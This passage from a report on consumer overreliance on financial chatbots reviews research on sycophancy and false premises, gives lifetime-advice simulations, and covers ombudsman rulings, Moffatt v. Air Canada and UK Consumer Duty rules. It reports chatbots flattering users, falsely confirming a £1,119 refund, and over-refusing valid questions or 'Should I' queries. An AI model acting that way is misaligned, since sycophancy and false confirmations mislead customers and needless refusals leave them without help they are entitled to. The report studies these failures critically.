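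Training may add to the problem by making models sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. Developers adjust models to produce answers that score well, and answers that agree with the user may score better than answers that contradict her. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Financial Services* (2026), Delicia Hand of Consumer Reports argues that sycophancy comes from what training rewards, which is often continued engagement, and that telling a model not to agree with everything won't fix it. Her example is a chatbot that endorses a risky investment.

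These two explanations lead to different predictions. If a model only overlooks what a question assumes, it shouldn't matter how firmly the customer states her false belief. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that it does matter, which suggests that the failure to correct false beliefs comes partly from a tendency to agree. If firmer wording makes a correction less likely, customers who are overconfident about money may be the least likely to get one.

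Newer models are better at handling false premises, but they still miss many. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle the obvious ones that earlier models struggled with, so tests need subtler ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested several widely used models in 2026, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The reasoning models were 2% to 11% more accurate than the others, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false premises. The questions were about health, science and general knowledge, so the rate for questions about money could be higher or lower.

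Small models vary widely in how often they make up answers to questions with a false premise. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on people's own devices did so for 69.1% of 110 such questions, while three other small models did so for between about 7% and 26%. A bank that picks a small model to save money therefore can't infer from another model's results how often its own will correct customers.

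Rewarding a model for every objection it raises would also be a mistake. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, challenged none of 120 false premises when asked only to answer. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also objected to 57% of 120 questions that had nothing wrong with them. A customer who keeps getting false corrections may start to ignore valid ones.

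Some mistaken assumptions are about how to solve a problem, rather than about facts. For example, a customer who can't pay her gas bill might ask how to withdraw cash on her credit card. She has said nothing false, and an assistant could answer accurately, but she might be much better off asking the gas company for a payment plan. *XYBench* (2026) tests whether models notice that a user has chosen a poor way to reach her goal, and argues that earlier benchmarks mostly missed such cases because they looked for factual errors. Which?'s question about the ISA allowance would also have missed this kind of failure.

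### How the same assistant can serve people unequally

Two customers can get different advice from the same assistant because they describe their problems differently. The simulations mentioned earlier, in which questions from people with low financial literacy led to less wealth at 60, come from *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages each to an AI adviser, and kept those of 952 people: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest.

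The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who started work at 22 with no savings. For each year of a simulated person's life, the procedure was as follows:

1. The computer picked messages written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, answered the messages.
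3. A second model turned the advice into exact amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulation applied chance events, such as a pay rise, a lost job or a fall in the stock market, and moved on to the next year.

To compare two groups, Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation once with each group's messages, using the same chance events both times. Any difference in wealth therefore came from what people had written and how the model had answered.

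| Whose messages | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with lower financial literacy | People with higher literacy | 4.1% lower (about $46,000) | 1.64 points less of their wealth in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% lower (about $100,000) | Total savings 4.3% lower |
| Women | Men | 4.1% lower (about $60,000) | 2.94 points less of their wealth in stocks |

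Advice that leaves people with less wealth is not always worse. The model advised people with lower literacy to save slightly more and to hold fewer stocks, which exposed them to less risk. It advised people new to AI advice to save less, which left them with less wealth but more to spend before they turned 60.

The literacy result may also understate the gap for people who know least, because everyone who got at least one of five questions wrong was in the same group. The pension experiment also grouped together everyone without a perfect score.

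Even the groups that did worse might gain from following the advice. More than 20% of the survey respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, while nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. This assumes that people follow the advice exactly every year, which someone with rent arrears may be unable to do.

The information a customer leaves out can matter more than her literacy score. When messages mentioned financial hardship, the model recommended saving about 10 percentage points less of the person's income. A customer too embarrassed to mention her debts may therefore get advice to save money she needs for bills. Only 34% of people gave any dollar amount when describing their finances.

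The model also gave questionable advice about losing a job. When simulated income fell by about half, the model recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even if the person had enough savings to make up for some of the lost income. It recommended a smaller cut when the researchers replaced people's own messages with a detailed one that listed the person's circumstances and asked for professional planning. Most customers would not know how to write such a message, especially just after losing a job.

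Chance also affects the advice. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same messages five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation), about four times the average gap between the literacy groups. In any one year, chance could therefore affect a customer's advice more than her literacy does, but its effects tend to average out over a lifetime, unlike those of a consistent gap.

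A model might also treat people differently when they ask the same thing. To test this, the researchers took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. About two-thirds of the gap between the stock holdings recommended to men and to women came from differences in what they had written, and one-third from the label alone. Labels for race made no detectable difference. The researchers did not run this test for education or financial literacy, so their results don't show whether the model would give a worse answer to someone just because they seemed less educated.

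The pattern of advice was similar with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. But the simulation left out insurance, housing and debt management, which are common reasons to contact a bank or insurer. The survey also included too few people over 70 and too few on the lowest incomes.

### Account data, guardrails and belief

In its 2025 tests, Which? used a clean browser for each question, so the assistants had no information about the person asking. A bank's assistant may have access to a customer's balance, regular payments and account terms. It could then avoid some unsuitable answers, such as advising a customer with £40 left after bills to save £200 a month. But the agents in *Bank-World* also had relevant information, and they often used it incorrectly.

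Firms also add guardrails, such as a list of permitted topics or a set of approved replies. These should lead to fewer invented answers but more refusals and unresolved questions. We therefore can't apply the error rates of ChatGPT or Gemini to a bank's assistant, even if the bank uses the same underlying model.

Most of these tests also stop after one answer or a brief exchange. In a longer conversation, later answers can build on an uncorrected mistake. The customer who thinks her ISA allowance is £25,000 might go on to ask which funds to buy and how to transfer the money, and each sensible reply would make the false figure seem more reliable. A later question, such as one about the tax rules, might also expose the error. Only a test with several turns could show which happens more often.

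An error rate also counts absurd and plausible wrong answers equally, although customers are more likely to believe the plausible ones. A bank could therefore halve its assistant's error rate and still mislead more customers. To use invented figures, suppose an old keyword bot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and customers believe five of those. A language model that replaces it might get only 10 wrong, but customers might believe eight of those.

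Accurate answers can also lead to bad decisions. In a second FCA pilot, Ahmed and colleagues asked people to choose a savings account with the help of a question-and-answer page, a chatbot, or both. People could only ask the chatbot questions from a fixed list. Those who had only the chatbot were worse at choosing the right account, partly because many of them barely used it. But even people who used it a lot did worse than those with the page. A firm that checked only the accuracy of the chatbot's text would not have discovered this.

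## Complaints, disputes and reports from advisers

Complaints come from customers whose own money was at stake, unlike most people in the experiments. The complaints also mix two kinds of harm. Some customers know the chatbot can't help them but can't reach anyone who can. Others are misled by a wrong answer from the chatbot. Only the misled customers have over-relied, and they are less likely to complain because many never discover the mistake.

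### What the CFPB found

The CFPB based its 2023 report on chatbots partly on complaints from customers of US financial firms, though it did not say how many of them concerned chatbots. Most of the complaints it quotes came from customers who could not get what they needed through the chat. One tried to make a credit card payment due that day, but the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles. They expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another had received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe. The chat told them to log in, but they had no account. The CFPB calls these "doom loops". They can cost customers money, but neither of these customers had believed something false.

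A third complaint is closer to overreliance. A customer who asked a bank's chat service for help with a dispute was told that the bank would open one and give a provisional credit within 48 hours. The following Tuesday there was no credit and no sign of the dispute. The customer asked again, was promised the same thing, and waited another 48 hours without result. By believing the first promise, they lost several days in which they might have pursued the bank some other way. However, they wrote of chat "agents", so the promises may have come from staff, as in Mr C's case.

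The CFPB lists inaccurate information among the problems customers experience. But its detailed discussion of wrong answers cites tests of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and quotes no complaints. The CFPB warned in its press release that a wrong answer could lead someone to choose the wrong product or incur a fee. That is plausible, but the report does not establish how often it happened.

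### Complaints and reviews since 2024

Updating the CFPB's findings by searching its complaints database would be difficult. According to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints that year, 88% of them about credit or consumer reporting. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* describes an analysis of the 3.8 million complaint texts the CFPB had published by July 2026, which found that 43% were copies of templates people had bought or downloaded, often to get entries removed from their credit reports. Of the texts from 2025, 59.3% matched another complaint word for word. A fall in the percentage of complaints mentioning chatbots could therefore result solely from more people pasting in templates about credit reports.

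Two companies that sell technology to financial firms have analysed app and website reviews instead. Prolific North's *Computer says no* reports that negative reviews blaming chatbots rose 55% in a year across Europe's ten biggest money apps. In the same study, when people used a chatbot after something went wrong, it resolved the problem in only 11.4% of interactions. Booijen (2026), in *Customer sentiment study*, examined 6,400 reviews of 57 US institutions and found that in one in six negative reviews, the customer ended up having to visit a branch or send a letter or fax.

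These companies have an interest in finding faults that their products might fix. The increase in bad reviews might also reflect wider use of chatbots rather than worse chatbots. But even if the figures are accurate, they mostly describe blocked customers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The clearest ruling on a customer who relied on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline case mentioned at the start. Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case on written evidence.

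Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day he visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative told him the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed when he had to apply.

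He booked two one-way flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before he flew home. He and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 he sent a screenshot of the chat, and a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". He did not accept the airline's offer of a $200 coupon.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he had lost money as a result. Air Canada defended itself in three ways:

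- It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.
- It pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the linked page more than the chatbot.
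- It relied on the terms of its contract but did not provide them, so Rivers rejected this defence too.

Moffatt would have paid C$979.48 with bereavement fares, including taxes and charges, so Rivers awarded him the C$650.88 difference. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02.

Moffatt over-relied in the sense that he acted on a wrong answer when the right one was one click away. Rivers still found his reliance reasonable, so a customer can over-rely without being at fault. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was probably not a language model, and he may have over-relied on a prewritten reply.

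### What the ruling means for banks

Rivers based the duty of care on the relationship between a service provider and a consumer. Banks and insurers have the same relationship with their customers, so his reasoning is not specific to airlines. Bank and insurance chatbots can also contradict their companies' published terms, as Air Canada's did.

But the ruling has little formal authority. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the academic lawyer Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other lawyers). Judges elsewhere may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Air Canada also defended itself badly. If a bank produced contract terms telling customers not to rely on its chatbot, it would raise a question that Rivers didn't have to answer.

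Even so, lawyers still refer to the case. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) uses it to consider whether a South African company would be responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements.

A German court has since rejected a similar argument about checking. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable on 9 June 2026 for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google had argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court decided that the summaries were Google's own statements, and that Google was liable even if a careful reader could disprove them. Lucas (2026), in *What the Munich Google ruling means for insurers*, takes this to mean that disclaimers don't work. That may go too far for customer disputes. The publishers sued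 over false statements about themselves, so the court didn't have to decide whether they had reasonably relied on the summaries. When a customer sues a bank for relying on its chatbot, a warning could still affect whether the court thinks that reliance was reasonable.

### A bank chatbot and £1,119

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6062372* is a closer match for banks. This decision, from around the start of 2026, concerns the app-based bank Revolut. A customer, Mr M, had earned 1,119 loyalty points through a feature he said he had misunderstood. In September 2025 he asked Revolut's chatbot to undo this. The chatbot offered a one-time refund of £22.38, or 2p a point, but he didn't confirm that he agreed.

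Four days later he asked again, and the chatbot said the points were worth £1,119, fifty times too much. He asked it to go ahead, and it confirmed that it had. Later that day he asked whether the promise was contractually binding. The chatbot then admitted its mistake, so he asked for a human, who told him that the £1,119 was on its way after all. The next day the chatbot said it had paid him £22.38.

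Revolut paid Mr M £50 for the misleading information, and the ombudsman, Richard Walker, raised this to £100. Walker refused to award the £1,119 because Mr M had never been entitled to it. Mr M had told Revolut that he has ADHD, and his doctor confirmed that he had heightened anxiety and insomnia. Mr M said the financial pressure of losing the expected refund was substantial and destabilising. Walker took this into account when setting the compensation. But he also thought that Mr M should have questioned the larger figure, having seen the smaller one four days earlier, and that Mr M probably knew the larger figure was wrong.

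If Walker was right about that, Mr M may not have over-relied on the chatbot. He may have spotted a mistake and hoped that Revolut would have to honour it. But people who doubt an answer also seek confirmation, and Mr M eventually got it when the chat was handed to a member of staff, who made matters worse by repeating the chatbot's error. Walker did not discuss whether anxiety or ADHD might have made it harder for Mr M to judge which of the two figures was right.

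Moffatt recovered most of what he wanted, while Mr M and Mr C did not, although a similar principle applied in all three disputes. Rivers and Walker both tried to put the customer in the position he would have been in without the mistake. A correct answer would have let Moffatt apply for his discount before he flew, but it would have given Mr M only £22.38. Customers who believe they have money that doesn't exist can therefore expect an apology and a modest payment for distress, but they may have to repay whatever they spent in the meantime.

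### An insurance chatbot and a missing tab

The insurance case, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5285317* (2025), is much less serious. Mr E wanted to renew his home insurance with Aviva without having it renew automatically in later years. Aviva's chatbot told him to open his policy and choose "Details", but he couldn't find that option. A member of staff eventually explained that it would appear only after he had renewed. She also confirmed that the policy was not set to renew automatically and said that the chatbot sometimes got things wrong.

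Mr E lost no money. He complained mainly that the member of staff had been obstructive, and the ombudsman did not uphold his complaint. He could see that the chatbot's instruction didn't work because the tab wasn't there. If the chatbot had wrongly told him that his policy covered flood damage, he could not have spotted the error from his screen.

His complaint also shows how records can hide a chatbot's mistakes. He blamed the member of staff for changing her story, and she had to point out that the chatbot had given the earlier answer. Anyone who classified the complaint by its main allegation would have filed it under staff conduct.

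### Clients who arrive with wrong answers

Debt advisers see some of the misled people who never complain to a firm. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, its response to the Mills Review, said that the charity's advisers struggle with clients who don't believe them when their advice conflicts with a language model's. The charity had also seen clients harmed by acting on a model's bad advice. Mills heard similar accounts from others in the debt advice and consumer support sector. Advisers then had to steer these clients back to a safer course, which can be hard because misinformation may keep influencing people even after it is corrected.

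This is the most direct evidence of overreliance among people with money troubles, since the advisers could recognise the wrong answers and see that their clients believed them. But it concerns general-purpose assistants, and neither Citizens Advice nor Mills gives any numbers, so we don't know how often advisers meet such clients. Advisers are also more likely to remember a client who argued with them than one whom ChatGPT had correctly told to seek debt advice.

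Advisers see an unrepresentative group of the people who ask chatbots for help. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* reports that one in six people with a legal dispute in the past two years had used a chatbot to discuss it or draft complaints. These chatbot users were more likely than others to be young, male and employed, and to seek further help from Citizens Advice or a legal advice charity. If people with debts behave similarly, advisers meet a disproportionate number of AI users, but few of them are old. Advisers also don't see anyone who accepted a wrong answer and looked no further.

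Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* warns that debtors who follow incomplete or misleading chatbot answers may file for bankruptcy when they aren't eligible. The warning comes from legal practice rather than a count of cases.

### Complaints written with AI

In its response to the Mills Review, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of the replies people send after an initial assessment of their case. AI made some of these replies clearer, and the service thinks it could particularly help vulnerable people who find it hard to explain themselves in writing. Other replies cited misleading or non-existent laws, regulations and earlier ombudsman decisions.

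Someone who submits an invented ombudsman decision has over-relied on an assistant, whatever the merits of the complaint. Caseworkers have to check the references, which slows the case down, and the ombudsman service has found that heavy AI use can make people more entrenched and more likely to demand a final decision. A customer might turn down a fair offer because a chatbot told her the law entitled her to more. *Insurance complaints written by AI are slowing down resolutions* (Wood, 2026) reports similar delays in Australian insurance.

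These customers are easier to identify than those misled by a bank's chatbot because they put the false information in writing and sent it to an expert. The 35% figure includes people who only used AI to tidy up their grammar, so it is not a rate of overreliance.

### Mystery shopping

Mystery shoppers can report on conversations that would never lead to a complaint. The charity Money and Mental Health tested a bank's in-app chat with a shopper who said they were struggling with their mental health and it was affecting their spending. Stevens (2026) reports in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* that the chatbot recognised this and passed the shopper to a member of staff within about a minute. When the shopper said they weren't comfortable using the phone, the adviser transferred them to a specialist team in the same chat. The specialist discussed ways to control spending and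 checked what other support the shopper had.

The charity had worked with this bank for years, so the result shows what is possible rather than normal. The Lending Standards Board's shoppers had much less success with chatbots. One had to rephrase a question or choose from a list eight times before the chatbot offered a live agent. Overall, the Board found that 46% of shoppers who used a chatbot were not confident about their next steps or the support available, while 82% of those who spoke to a person were confident.

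Money and Mental Health tested the handoff, and the Lending Standards Board asked shoppers how they felt. Neither exercise measured overreliance. A shopper might have felt confident after a chatbot gave a clear, friendly but wrong answer.

A good handoff can still protect people from wrong answers, because a customer who reaches a specialist within a minute has little time to be misled. Vulnerable customers may also want this most. In the survey for The Payments Association, 39% asked for easier access to a human, more than asked for any other improvement.

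### Why few complaints are weak evidence of low harm

The Financial Ombudsman Service also told the Mills Review that it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI. This might be because firms' assistants rarely cause serious harm, particularly if most of them still give prewritten replies about simple matters. But for several reasons, there would be few complaints even if many customers were misled.

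The most basic limitation of complaints data is that, as in surveys, people can report only the problems they have noticed. The CFPB (2026) defines a complaint as a submission that expresses dissatisfaction or suspicion of wrongdoing, and a customer who believes a wrong answer feels neither. If she later notices a problem, she may not connect it to the chatbot. For instance, a customer who got bad advice about an overdraft may see only an unexpected charge and assume she miscalculated. The table uses invented figures to show how this could distort the complaints a bank receives.

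| | Blocked customers | Misled customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notice that something went wrong | 1,000 | 300 |
| Connect it to the chatbot | 900 | 100 |
| Complain (10% of those who make the connection) | 90 | 10 |

In this example, the two problems are equally common, but the bank receives nine times as many complaints about being blocked. The bank might respond by having its chatbot answer more questions instead of referring them to staff, which would mislead more people.

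Vulnerable customers may be especially likely to drop out along the way. Mills cites an FCA survey in which 45% of people with low financial capability agreed that there were suitable ways to contact a provider when they needed to, compared with 65% of all adults. Those who do complain also need evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat and kept writing to the airline for months. Someone who is ill or recently bereaved may not have a record of the chat or the energy to pursue a complaint.

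The ombudsman service's figures also leave out people misled by ChatGPT, whose complaints fall outside its remit. This helps to explain why complaint numbers can be low even though Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports harm to millions. That figure comes from a comparison site's survey covering health as well as money, and it doesn't measure how many people a bank's own assistant has misled.

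Even complaints within the remit may not count as complaints about AI. A chatbot had given both Mr M and Mr E the original wrong answer, but Mr M's complaint was about a request to cash in loyalty points and Mr E's was about an unhelpful member of staff.

A bank could learn more from its own records than from complaints. When it discovers that its assistant has given a wrong answer, it can find everyone who received that answer and see what they did next, including customers who still think the answer was right.

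## What UK rules require of firms

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires UK banks and insurers to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank that discovers its assistant has been giving a wrong answer therefore has a legal reason to look for the customers who received it. *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes from the Duty that firms should test their AI's outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and fix any problems they find.

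The Consumer Duty requires a bank to deliver good outcomes for its customers whether they deal with a menu-based chatbot, a language model or a person. It sets no maximum error rate for chatbots, and each bank has to decide for itself how much overreliance is too much.

### The Consumer Duty in one conversation

A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) summarises the Duty's three general rules: firms must act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Firms must also deliver four outcomes, on products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. A chatbot mostly affects understanding and support.

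Suppose a customer has moved an old debt to a credit card that charges no interest on transferred balances, and she wrongly believes the 0% rate covers everything on the card. She asks her bank's assistant how to pay for a £600 washing machine with "my interest-free card", and it correctly explains how to add the card to her phone. The card charges 2% a month on purchases, so she will pay £12 a month in interest for as long as she owes the full £600. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation, not an FCA ruling.

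| Part of the Duty | What the firm must do | What this could mean for the card customer |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Deal with customers honestly, fairly and openly | The bank must not keep quiet about the interest in order to earn it |
| Foreseeable harm | Avoid causing harm it could have anticipated | If customers often make this mistake, the bank should test whether its assistant corrects it |
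| Financial objectives | Support what customers are trying to achieve | She wants to borrow without interest, so the assistant should tell her that this card won't let her |
| Consumer understanding | Help customers make effective, timely and properly informed decisions | She needs to know the purchase rate before she pays, in words she can follow |
| Consumer support | Let customers get the benefits of what they bought | If she later disputes the interest, she should be able to reach someone who can deal with it |

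One missed correction probably wouldn't breach the Duty, because the FCA expects firms to act reasonably, not perfectly. A pattern of missed corrections is more serious. If 5,000 customers ask similar questions in a year and the assistant corrects only 500 of them, a bank that has seen those records can hardly claim that the harm to the other 4,500 was unforeseeable.

It is less clear when a bank acts in bad faith by leaving a customer's mistake uncorrected. Under FCA guidance on the good faith rule, firms should not exploit customers' behavioural biases or take advantage of their circumstances, such as a vulnerability. A mistaken assumption is a gap in knowledge rather than a bias, but deliberately profiting from it would hardly be fair dealing. If the assistant failed to detect the assumption, the bank may have been careless without exploiting anyone. The case for bad faith would be stronger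 if the bank had adjusted the assistant to encourage card spending.

Mills worried about this second possibility. An AI interface can look neutral even when the firm has optimised it for sales. It could play down a policy's exclusions, discourage a customer from switching, or learn which wording works best on each person. Which? raised a similar concern about "exploitative personalisation" in its response to the review.

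Customers also keep some responsibility for their own decisions. The Duty is meant to put them in a position to take that responsibility, and the ombudsmen who decided Mr C's and Mr M's complaints expected both men to question a surprising figure. The card customer's bank could point out that her card agreement stated the purchase rate, but that defence would be weak if she had just told the assistant what she believed and it had answered as though she were right.

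A bank may also find it hard to prove that customers understood a language model's answers. It can test a prewritten reply on a few hundred people and then show everyone the same text, but a language model might explain a card's interest rate in thousands of different ways, some clearer than others. Mills expects firms to find it harder to produce evidence of understanding as conversations become more personalised.

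### What firms owe vulnerable customers

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers*, known as FG21/1, explains how firms should treat people affected by the four drivers of vulnerability. Firms should understand these customers' needs, make sure staff can recognise and respond to them, take them into account when designing products and services, and check the results. The aim is for vulnerable customers to get outcomes as good as everyone else's.

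An assistant that is equally accurate for everyone could still leave some customers with worse outcomes. In an invented example, every group of customers gets 5 wrong answers in 100. Most customers notice 4 of the 5, but those with low financial literacy notice only 1, so they act on four times as many wrong answers. A bank that compared only accuracy would find no difference between the groups.

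A firm may also not know which customers are vulnerable. Santander was apparently unaware of Mr C's ADHD when its agent misinformed him. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI*, the Financial Ombudsman Service has warned that rigid or opaque systems may overlook complex or unusual vulnerabilities. For example, a program that looks for the word "disability" would miss a customer who writes that she "can't take much in since the operation".

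Firms can avoid some of this problem by designing the assistant to protect customers who don't disclose their circumstances. If it told every customer the purchase rate before explaining how to pay with a balance-transfer card, nobody would have to mention an operation to get the warning, though other customers would have to read one extra sentence.

### Information, targeted support and regulated advice

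UK rules also limit how much help an assistant can give. Suppose a customer with £20,000 in savings asks her bank whether she should invest it. The bank's assistant could give her three kinds of answer:

- It could explain how investing differs from saving and what the risks are. This is information, or guidance.
- It could suggest a type of fund that the bank has chosen for people with a lot of cash and no expensive debts. This is targeted support, which lets authorised firms make recommendations on pensions and investments to groups of customers with common characteristics.
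- It could ask about her mortgage, health and retirement plans, then recommend putting £8,000 into a particular fund. This is regulated advice, because it is a personal recommendation based on her circumstances.

A firm needs permission to give regulated advice and must ensure that its recommendations are suitable for the customer. Language models make it difficult to give information without also giving advice. If a customer asks, "What would you do in my position?", a model with access to her balance might move from information to a personal recommendation in a single sentence. A cautious bank may therefore instruct its assistant to refuse any question that begins "Should I".

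This restriction reduces the risk that a customer over-relies on the bank's assistant, but she may then ask ChatGPT the same question. Regulated firms told Mills that general-purpose assistants, which don't have equivalent obligations, provide personalised help that the firms can't offer. The restriction might therefore lead customers with important questions to use assistants that offer them less protection.

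Similar boundaries exist for mortgages and debt. A customer in arrears who asks which debt to pay first may be asking for regulated debt advice, so a bank's assistant might refuse to answer when she most needs help. A refusal alone would leave her to guess, which a good handoff to a debt adviser would prevent.

The boundary between information and advice does not justify leaving simple mistakes uncorrected. An assistant that tells the card customer that purchases cost 2% a month is describing the product, not making a personal recommendation. If a bank's lawyers have stopped the assistant from discussing anything close to advice, they may also have blocked useful corrections.

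Mills suggests that if AI becomes more capable and the risk of errors falls, the FCA could reconsider targeted support so that firms can use AI to give people more individual help. Only about 9% of UK adults receive regulated advice in a year, so many people might benefit. But the suggestion also depends on customers noticing when a personalised answer is wrong. Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025) reports that some respondents to the FCA feared people would engage with AI advice only superficially.

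### When the adviser is a general-purpose assistant

If the card customer had asked ChatGPT about her washing machine, she would have had much less protection. The Consumer Duty covers firms that the FCA regulates, and the company behind a general-purpose assistant usually isn't one of them. She couldn't normally take a complaint about ChatGPT's answer to the ombudsman either. Consumer law might help her, but its effectiveness can depend on the context, according to a 2025 Law Commission paper that Mills cites.

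The UK regulates financial activities rather than types of company. A technology company therefore needs FCA authorisation if its assistant carries out a regulated activity "by way of business", which means continuously and for commercial purposes. Explaining what a pension is doesn't meet that test, but a paid service that recommends specific pension funds to individuals might. A long, personal conversation with a chatbot can fall between these examples, and it is often unclear whether it meets the test.

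Customers may not know which kind of assistant they are using. Mills notes that some financial firms have built apps that work inside ChatGPT. A customer could ask such an app about her account and then, in the same window, ask ChatGPT what to do about the balance. If ChatGPT's answer is wrong, she may reasonably believe that it came from her bank.

Mills recommended that the FCA review how people use general-purpose assistants for their finances, and finish within three to six months of July 2026. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change what falls under regulation, or leave things as they are. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reported in July that the FCA was considering whether to regulate these assistants.

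### What Mills proposed for vulnerable people

Mills argued that AI could help people who struggle with reading, numbers or confidence to understand their choices and act on them, and he did not conclude that firms should keep it away from vulnerable customers. For instance, an AI agent that finds cheaper insurance could help a customer who would never have compared policies herself.

Mills also warned that people who use AI repeatedly may become worse at judging its answers, less likely to question them, and less able to cope when the service is unavailable. This is closer to dependence than to overreliance on a single answer. There is little evidence of it in banking. Academics and consumer groups raised it with the review as a new risk, and one of the two studies Mills cites was about people writing essays with ChatGPT.

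He mainly called for designs that encourage appropriate scrutiny instead of passive acceptance. He suggested that the FCA consider AI whenever it next reviews its guidance on vulnerability and the Consumer Duty, and publish examples to help firms. He also wanted firms to keep other routes open for customers who can't or don't want to use AI. Like the rest of the review, these were suggestions to the FCA and impose no requirements on banks.

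The most ambitious proposal for consumers was a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability and give them inclusive access to AI guidance they could trust. If the service had nothing to sell, it would give customers a way to check their bank's answers, which many currently lack. It might also narrow the gap between people who can pay for better AI and people who can't. In Yonder's survey for the review, 11% of AI users paid for an AI tool for personal use or study.

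Many of the people a public service could help may not use it. 24% of Yonder's respondents said nothing would encourage them to use AI for day-to-day financial management, and these people were generally older and on lower incomes. Those who did use the service might check its answers less, because people tend to trust an assistant more when it comes from a well-known provider. The service would therefore need to be more accurate than the assistants it was meant to check.

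In October 2026, EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* reported that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations Mills made in the review into its existing work.

### What the FCA published in October

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, a collection of examples for firms. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (keeping services running when something fails).

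Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, discussed good and poor practice the same day in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Grice (2026) reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that firms were using AI for purposes such as letting customers reach a human, depending on how serious their complaint was. Rusu criticised tools that met no defined need, excluded vulnerable consumers or had overstated capabilities.

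Overstated capabilities are the most relevant of these to overreliance. If a bank calls its chatbot a "personal money expert", a customer has good reason to assume that its answers take her circumstances into account. Being able to reach a human also helps, but Mr M's case shows that this works only if the human checks what the chatbot said.

Rusu also called on providers of general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to explain the limits of their models' financial information through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA has little power to require these disclaimers unless the providers carry out regulated activities.

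The content of a disclaimer may matter as much as its clarity. Most of the young investors in the FCA's research already knew that AI can be wrong, so they would learn little from a warning about accuracy. A disclaimer that the ombudsman can't take complaints about ChatGPT would at least correct a common false belief, but only trials can show whether it would change what people do.

### The November statement on AI agents

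The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) covers assistants that take actions. It followed the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026), a joint statement by four UK regulators that explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a bank and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplied it. They should understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs. So if a bank's AI agent makes a bad transfer, the bank can't defend itself by blaming the company that built the model.

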